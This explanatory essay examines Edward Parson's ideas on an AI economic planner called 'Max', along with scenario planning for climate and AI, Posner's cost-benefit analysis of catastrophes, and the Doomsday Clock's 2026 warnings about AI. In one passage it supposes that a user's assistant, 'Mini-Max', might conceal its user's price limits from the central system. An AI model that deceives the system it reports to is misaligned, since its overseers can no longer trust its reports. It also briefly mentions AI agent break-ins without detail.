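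Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist, replied in the 1930s that planners could set provisional prices and correct them by trial and error, for example by raising the price of anything that ran short. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek answered that this was impossible in practice because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly. One person might know, for example, which bakery is selling yesterday's muffins at half price.

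In his last reply, published after his death, Lange argued that computers had made the problem easy. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". It also reports that Victor Glushkov's 1962 plan for a Soviet computer network alarmed Washington enough for the CIA to create a task force.

Parson thinks the argument stalled because both sides were guessing about future machines. He avoids guessing by assuming Max has unlimited computing power. He doesn't assume unlimited data, because people have to supply much of it and may have reasons not to. He also assumes that people still choose what to consume, that goods are still scarce, and that many people still work, mostly in firms.

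### Three versions of Max

Quantity Max works like an old-fashioned planner. It sends each firm its materials and workers and tells it what to produce. With unlimited computing power, all the quantities match. But each firm's managers have their own interests and have information that Max lacks. They can cut quality, divert supplies, mistreat workers or dump waste. Max could reduce this by giving more detailed orders, but then there would be little point in having managers. Parson rejects Quantity Max because faster computers don't change the managers' incentives.

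Price Max sets every price and lets firms decide what to do. Managers can keep some of the profit, so they have a reason to find cheaper inputs and make better products. But to set the right prices, Max needs data on available resources and their alternative uses, production methods, and what consumers want. Parson thinks much of this data now exists, since companies such as Amazon already plan huge operations by algorithm. Even so, Max would do a lot of work to reproduce prices that a market generates anyway.

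Pigovian Max, the version Parson prefers, starts from market prices. Buyers and sellers agree on a price, and Max adds a tax or subsidy to account for externalities, which are costs or benefits to people outside the sale. Buyers and sellers would see the adjustment before committing to the sale. The name comes from the economist A. C. Pigou, who proposed such taxes and subsidies.

Suppose a liter of fuel sells for $1.00, which just covers the cost of supplying it, and burning it does 40 cents of harm to other people. Max adds 40 cents, so a driver pays $1.40. Someone who values the liter at $2.00 still buys it, but someone who values it at $1.20 doesn't, which is the right result because the liter's full cost is $1.40.

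Governments already tax fuel, but Max would adjust the price of any good with large external effects and update the adjustments as conditions changed. It would also subsidize goods that benefit people other than the buyer, such as education and health care. Parson thinks the system might be fairly unobtrusive if a small number of goods cause most of the external effects.

### A tax that stops no trades

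Pigovian Max could also raise revenue without discouraging trade, if it knew enough about each buyer and seller. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $10 for something and the seller will accept as little as $6. The sale creates a surplus of $4. If Max takes $1 in tax, the buyer could pay $8.50 and the seller receive $7.50. Each would still be $1.50 better off, so the sale would go ahead.

An ordinary flat tax of $1 would stop a sale between a buyer willing to pay up to $6.50 and a seller willing to accept as little as $6. Economists call the lost 50 cents of surplus a deadweight loss. Max could avoid it by taking a quarter of the surplus from each sale, which would be $1 from the first and 12.5 cents from the second.

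To do this, Max needs accurate information about both limits, which people have good reason to hide. A buyer who seems willing to pay only $7 would owe less tax. Parson imagines a personal assistant, "Mini-Max", that gives the main system only the information about its user that the system needs. But an assistant loyal to its user might conceal the user's limit. Parson suggests that such conflicts might not matter if Max got every price right, but getting the prices right is much of the difficulty. He also concedes that people might put less effort into finding good deals if they knew Max would intervene afterwards.

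### What Max would aim for

If Max only corrected externalities and market power, it might not need a full definition of social welfare. It would need one to charge poor buyers less or pay poor sellers more, as Parson suggests it could. He proposes adding up individual welfare and letting a democratic process set four parameters:

- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
- how much less to count effects that lie further in the future
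- how strongly to avoid bad outcomes when the future is uncertain
- how to weigh material consumption against other things, such as the environment

A legislature could set these values, or they could be an election issue, or a randomly chosen jury of citizens could decide. Parson thinks this would make economic policy easier to debate, but says his optimism deserves skepticism.

Even if the parameters are simple, small changes in them could have very large effects. Suppose the fuel's 40 cents of harm occurs 50 years from now. If Max discounts the future by 1% a year, that harm adds about 24 cents to the price, but at 3% it adds about 9 cents. Fuel companies would therefore care a great deal about the discount rate.

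Parson considers capture, in which a group bends Max to its own purposes, the biggest risk in choosing the objective function. One of Max's jobs is to reduce rents, meaning income above what is needed to keep a producer or resource in its present use, but control over Max would be the richest source of rents in the economy. Parson hoped that limiting politics to a few broad parameters would make it harder to favor particular companies. But there are many technical steps between those parameters and an actual price, and few people could tell if someone had interfered with them. Max would also look neutral. Parson recommends transparency and a way for people to appeal, but admits he has little more to offer.

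He also worries about Max's power over individuals. If Max can adjust each sale to the people involved, it might begin by penalizing firms that make their workers miserable. A majority might then want it to penalize people who are grumpy or hold unpopular religious beliefs. By controlling what people earn and pay, Max could exercise what Parson calls "unassailable, individualized tyranny". Colleagues who had lived under Soviet-style governments, or whose families had, told him that adopting Max would foreseeably lead to tyranny.

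Parson replies that Pigovian Max resembles a sales tax, which liberal democracies already accept. This is a reasonable defense of the fuel charge, which Max can apply without knowing who the driver is, but a weaker one of the tax on surplus, which depends on detailed knowledge of each person. A government could avoid much of the danger by having Max set one adjustment for each type of good, but it could then no longer tax without stopping any trades or reduce inequality sale by sale.

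### The case for markets

Human Progress discusses Max in an article first published in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2025. It argues that prices emerge when people bid for things with their own money, so before then nobody knows them and a computer has nothing to collect.

Entrepreneurs are central to this argument. Someone who starts a new kind of business is betting on demand that may not yet appear in any data. A profit encourages others to follow, and a loss gives the owner a reason to stop. Private property matters because people take more care when they bear the losses from their own mistakes. Entrepreneurs also rely on what Hayek's followers call tacit knowledge, such as a feel for a trade, which they may be unable to put into words. More computing power doesn't help if the necessary information doesn't exist or nobody can express it.

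Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, add that AI could make planning harder. Once companies and consumers use AI to make decisions, a planner has to predict what all those systems will do, including how they will respond to one another.

These are strong arguments against Quantity Max and serious ones against Price Max. Pigovian Max avoids many of them because it leaves markets in place. People still own businesses and bid with their own money, and entrepreneurs don't need permission to try something new. Human Progress correctly describes Max as an overlay on markets, but most of its argument is against replacing them. That argument applies better to another of its targets, the computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis, whose *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies* (2024) discusses computerized central planning. Human Progress describes his proposal as a network of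 data hubs and learning algorithms that would guide production.

AI may also have weakened the argument from tacit knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI can record local knowledge that people previously could not pass on, and that this changes who is best placed to make decisions. Parson calls it "a contestable assumption" that better sensors and incentives would keep the problem manageable. But the argument about entrepreneurs still stands, because recording what people know is different from discovering what nobody knows yet.

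It matters most for Parson's plan to remove rents. He admits that the line between a rent and a normal profit is disputed and depends on how risky the business was. If ten ventures cost $1 million each, and nine fail while one returns $12 million, the successful one looks enormously profitable, but the ten together earn only 20%. If Max took most of the winner's gain, few people would fund the next ten. Parson suggests prizes or extra payments for innovators, but someone would have to judge what each innovation was worth.

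Externalities raise a similar difficulty. Most pollution damage has no market price, so Max has to estimate it, and he faces Hayek's problem again in the part of the job that markets don't do. Parson answers that regulators already make such estimates with crude methods, and Max could at least copy them. I accept that as a case for better regulation, but it doesn't show that Max would get the prices right.

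Owners would also face adjustments that could change. For example, a scientific discovery about a chemical might sharply raise the tax on products that contain it. Human Progress warns that entrepreneurs who fear expropriation or opaque rules may invest less or leave. Parson would phase in large changes to limit the disruption, though the harm would then continue for longer. He also suggests trying narrower versions, such as one that covers only very large companies, or a "Capital Max" that competes with private investors in choosing which businesses to fund.

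### How Max might come about

Parson describes three routes to Max. In one, a country adopts it all at once by political decision. Voters would first want proof that it worked, which would take years of publicly supported testing, and companies that profit from pollution or market power would fight it. Parson thinks this route is very unlikely without a severe economic crisis.

Max could instead start small, perhaps in a close-knit community or in companies that sovereign wealth funds control. The participants would have to do much of their trade with one another and stop people from avoiding Max's adjustments by trading with outsiders.

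In the last route, a few private companies might come to plan so much of the economy that the public finds their power intolerable, and a government might then take over their AI systems and data. Parson calls this a revolutionary change, with the risk of violence that revolutions carry.

But taking over the systems might not be enough. A company doesn't need its AI to measure people's well-being, put a value on pollution or identify the company's own excess profits. If those abilities require different data and research, decisions companies make now could rule out public uses later. The people who control AI could also use it to gain more wealth and power, and then use those to build better AI. Parson therefore calls for large, early public investment in AI designed for public benefit, and says this may be the most radical suggestion in the paper. He warns governments not to equate the success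 of local technology companies with public benefit.

The technical part of this warning looks less serious in 2026 than it did in 2020, because a hospital or a government department can now use the same general-purpose models as a shop. The part about power still applies. OpenAI says it does not want AI "whose benefits or control are concentrated in the hands of a few". Wide access can spread the benefits, but under the Model Spec OpenAI still sets the boundaries for everyone else.

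## How should governments prepare for futures and catastrophes they cannot predict?

Max was a scenario, and Parson had studied scenarios long before he wrote about AI. In *Global-Change Scenarios*, a 2007 report for the US Climate Change Science Program, Parson, Burkett and colleagues reviewed how climate researchers had built and used scenarios. In *Useful Global-Change Scenarios* (2008), Parson drew on the team's conclusions to propose changes.

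### Planning without a forecast

A scenario describes something that could happen, rather than forecasting what will, so that people can ask how a decision would turn out if it did. Military planners developed the method in war games, which they used to train officers and test plans. Cold War analysts extended it to political crises, and businesses later adopted it for long-term strategy.

Parson recommends scenarios when the stakes are high, the decision can't wait, and nobody understands the problem well enough to reduce it to probabilities. Planners may not know what causes an outcome, who else will influence it, or what those people want.

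Climate scenarios have drawn political attacks because they affect how urgent climate change looks. Opponents of emissions limits attack scenarios in which emissions grow quickly, and supporters attack those in which they grow slowly. Critics of one well-known set claimed that it overestimated emissions by comparing incomes in rich and poor countries incorrectly. The overestimate later proved insignificant, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*.

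Parson concedes that scenarios are speculative, but thinks this complaint is "beside the point". People who refuse to speculate still have to make assumptions about the future, often that it will resemble the present. Robust decision-making also needs scenarios, because somebody has to describe the futures in which a choice should work.

### Who needs which scenario

A company's managers can help write the scenarios used to plan its strategy. Climate scenarios have far too many users for that, and the users need different things. A coastal planner needs local estimates of sea level and storm surges. A government choosing an emissions target needs to know what other countries might do. An investor in a power station may care less about the climate than about climate policy during the station's working life. Yet Parson and colleagues found in 2007 that most climate scenarios were used in scientific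 assessments and models and did not directly address anyone's decisions.

Parson proposed that central bodies produce what most users need, such as projections of emissions and temperature, and that local organizations add the rest. The central bodies would publish all their reasoning, including weak points and disagreements, so that users could change any assumption they didn't accept. He admitted that this is laborious and sometimes embarrassing.

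Parson also wanted scenario teams to publish probabilities where they could. The teams often described their emissions paths as "all plausible" and wouldn't say whether the middle of the range was more likely than the ends. He accepted that approach for complicated stories about society, but not for a range of emissions.

Parson's best argument for assigning probabilities to scenarios is that they make it easier to include extreme cases. If a worst case appears beside other scenarios without a probability, readers may think it likely, so authors tend to leave it out. For example, the sea-level scenarios in the IPCC assessment that was current in 2008 excluded the loss of a major ice sheet. If the authors had included it and called it a 1-in-100 possibility, a coastal city could have considered it without treating it as the expected outcome. But readers can mistake a guess for a measurement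 when it is written as a number, so the authors would also have had to say how little they knew.

### Scenarios for AI

The method suits AI because past trends are a weak guide to its future. Suppose the best AI agent can do tasks that take a person 16 hours. If that figure doubles every year, in three years the best agent will be able to do tasks that take a person about three working weeks. If it doubles every six months, those tasks will be about six working months long. If progress stops, the figure will still be 16 hours. A few years of data may not be enough to tell which of these futures is coming, and a government that planned only for the middle one would be poorly prepared for the others.

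Parson and his AI PULSE co-authors thought AI's effects would depend heavily on who controls it, which even a perfect forecast of what AI can do would leave out. Two scenarios could therefore assume the same technology, with many companies and public bodies running the best systems in one and a single company running them in the other. A competition regulator would learn more from comparing those two than from another projection of technical progress, but an electricity planner might only want to know how much power the data centers would use.

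Planners can easily drop scenarios about institutions as their work proceeds. Parson noticed that some climate exercises began with narratives but relied more and more on numbers, partly because numbers looked more scientific to reviewers. AI researchers have plenty of test scores and could make the same mistake. Forecasters can reasonably assign a probability to an AI agent being able to complete tasks of a given length, but they have much less basis for estimating the chance that AI will weaken the courts. On Parson's reasoning, they could describe that future without giving it a number.

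### A price on the end of the world

Richard Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, was much more willing to use numbers. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), he argued that governments neglect disasters that could end civilization, and that cost-benefit analysis can help even when the probabilities are little better than guesses. He focused on asteroid strikes, climate change, bioterrorism, and a hypothetical accident in which a particle collider turns the Earth into a ball of "strange matter" about 100 meters across. In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book, Parson found Posner's warnings more convincing than his method.

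Posner's main tool was "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided what people spend each year to avoid a disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. If the best estimate of the real probability is much higher, people should probably spend more.

He put annual spending on the asteroid risk at $4 million and applied the rule to two sizes of asteroid:

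| | 10-kilometer asteroid | 2-kilometer asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| Lives lost | 12 billion, half of them future lives | 1.5 billion |
| Value of each life | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Total loss | $600 trillion | $3,000 trillion |
| Annual probability implied by spending | about 1 in 150 million | about 1 in 750 million |
| Estimated annual probability | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 250,000 |

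Spending looks roughly right for the larger asteroid, but for the smaller one, the estimated risk is about 3,000 times what the spending implies. Posner concluded that governments should do more and supported plans for new telescopes to find and track dangerous objects. Parson agrees and adds that nobody was developing a way to deflect an asteroid.

The table also oddly puts the cost of an asteroid that kills everyone at a fifth of the cost of one that kills a quarter of humanity, because Posner sharply reduced the value of a life when the chance of death was below one in a million. Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the reduction "remotely persuasive". If each life were worth $2 million in both cases, the larger asteroid would cost $24,000 trillion, and the case for spending more would be strong for both.

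### What the calculation leaves out

Parson also objects that the rule compares total spending with total risk, when the important question is how much safety more spending would buy. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending reduces the probability of a disaster by *a*%. The best level of spending is then:

spending = *a* × probability × loss

Posner's rule leaves out *a*, so it gives the right answer only when *a* is 1. If nothing people do can reduce the risk, *a* is zero and they should spend nothing on prevention, however terrible the disaster. Parson would tolerate the rule as a rough guide when the numbers are very far apart, as they are for the smaller asteroid.

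The collider is a harder case. Posner first assumed that it would produce $250 million of benefits a year, for a net benefit of $400 million. He then put the chance of it destroying the Earth at 1 in 10 million a year. Over ten years, that risk had an expected cost of about $500 million, so the collider was no longer worth running. But Parson points out that scientists at the European laboratory CERN had put the chance at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. With that figure, the expected cost falls to only $10 million, and the collider is worth running.

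Parson thought better estimates might not settle the matter, because people disagree about how much danger they should accept in the pursuit of knowledge. Bioterrorism raises a similar conflict between security and liberty. Posner recognized that his calculation couldn't resolve that conflict, and argued directly for more restrictions on research and civil liberties. Parson partly sympathized, and noted that a successful attack would probably lead to much harsher restrictions. But he thought Posner had ignored that security advocates had failed to show they respected liberty. Parson was "deeply skeptical" about whom to trust with these decisions, particularly since some of the debate would have to be secret.

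Other critics worried about who would make the decisions. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) quotes a review that called Posner "addicted to the rule of experts" and criticized his plan for a "science court" to examine dangerous government research.

### What precaution requires

Posner proposed a modest version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against serious harms before they are certain the harms will occur. He argued that people in rich countries gain little from consuming more, so extra wealth is unlikely to justify an extra risk of catastrophe. Parson thinks this may well be correct, but complains that Posner never made the idea precise or showed when he was using it.

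Parson believes that cost-benefit analysis can guide precaution against some catastrophes. Protection from asteroids mostly requires public spending, and protection from climate change mostly requires regulation and investment. In both cases governments are trying to buy safety at an acceptable price. But restrictions on research or civil liberties affect what kind of society people live in, and Parson doubts that adding up what each person would pay can represent that choice.

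He also warned against looking only at the worst case. Suppose one disaster would kill a billion people and has a one-in-a-million chance each year. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Another disaster that would kill a million people and has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year has an expected toll of 10,000. Parson thought that such "mild to moderate catastrophes" might account for most of the expected harm from some risks. In 2019, he and his co-authors likewise suggested that AI's mid-range effects might matter most.

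In 2004, Posner largely set AI aside. He mentioned superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people, and described the film *The Matrix* at some length, but thought such machines were decades of scientific advance away. Parson reported this without objecting, although he expected science to create more catastrophic risks within "a few years or decades". In *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2005) was disappointed that Posner gave AI so little attention. Two decades later, Posner's reason for setting AI aside is much weaker.

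Posner's rule would be easy to apply to AI but might not help much. Suppose a government spends $1 billion a year on preventing an AI catastrophe that would cost $1,000 trillion. That spending implies a probability of one in a million a year, and anyone who thinks the real figure is 1 in 1,000 would want to do more. But the government would still have to decide whether to fund safety research, restrict what companies may build, or monitor more closely what people do with AI. The last two raise the conflicts over freedom that Posner's rule couldn't settle.

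### The Doomsday Clock

Parson credited Posner's book with using shock to draw attention to neglected dangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has used the Doomsday Clock for much the same purpose since 1947. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. Midnight on the Clock represents global catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, made up of experts on nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, sets the time each year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

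The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists did not list Parson as a board member in the biographies it published with its January statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), or on an earlier version of its *Science and Security Board* page. In June, it announced two appointments in *Jeffrey Lewis and Herbert Lin join the Bulletin’s Science and Security Board* (2026). Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist, also serves on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team.

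The Clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 2018, when the board warned that disinformation was making democracies vulnerable. In 2020 the board moved it to 100 seconds and called "cyber-enabled information warfare" a threat multiplier because it weakened society's ability to respond to nuclear war and climate change. The board moved the Clock to 90 seconds in 2023, largely because of the war in Ukraine, and to 89 in 2025. On January 27, 2026, it set the Clock at 85 seconds, the closest it has ever been to midnight.

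AI was one of several reasons for the latest move of the Doomsday Clock. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that AI could help people design new pathogens, and that convincing fake videos could make it harder for the public to agree on facts. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. It also reported that the head of US Strategic Command expected a human would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, but thought AI might become part of the systems advising that person. The Bulletin considered it seriously dangerous to rely too heavily on such systems if nobody can explain their output.

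These are mostly mid-range risks, in which people misuse AI or trust it too much. The break-ins by AI agents came later in the year. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026) report in *AI for peace* that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican in July warned that the combination of AI and nuclear weapons was rapidly eroding human control over existential decisions.

The Clock is a weak measure of risk because it combines wars, warming, disease and AI in one figure, and the board doesn't publish a probability for each danger or a formula for turning them into seconds. Nobody can tell how much of the move from 89 to 85 was due to AI, or whether 85 seconds means twice the danger of 170. The Clock is much less transparent than Parson wanted scenarios to be. But the Bulletin presents it as an image that conveys danger, and the board publishes its reasons and recommendations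 with it. In January the board urged the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, particularly in nuclear command.

A scenario would be more useful to the officials who have to write those guidelines. They could imagine that an AI system reports an incoming missile attack, a second source shows nothing, and the president has ten minutes to decide. They could then work out who would check the report, what evidence that person would need, and whether there would be time to get it.
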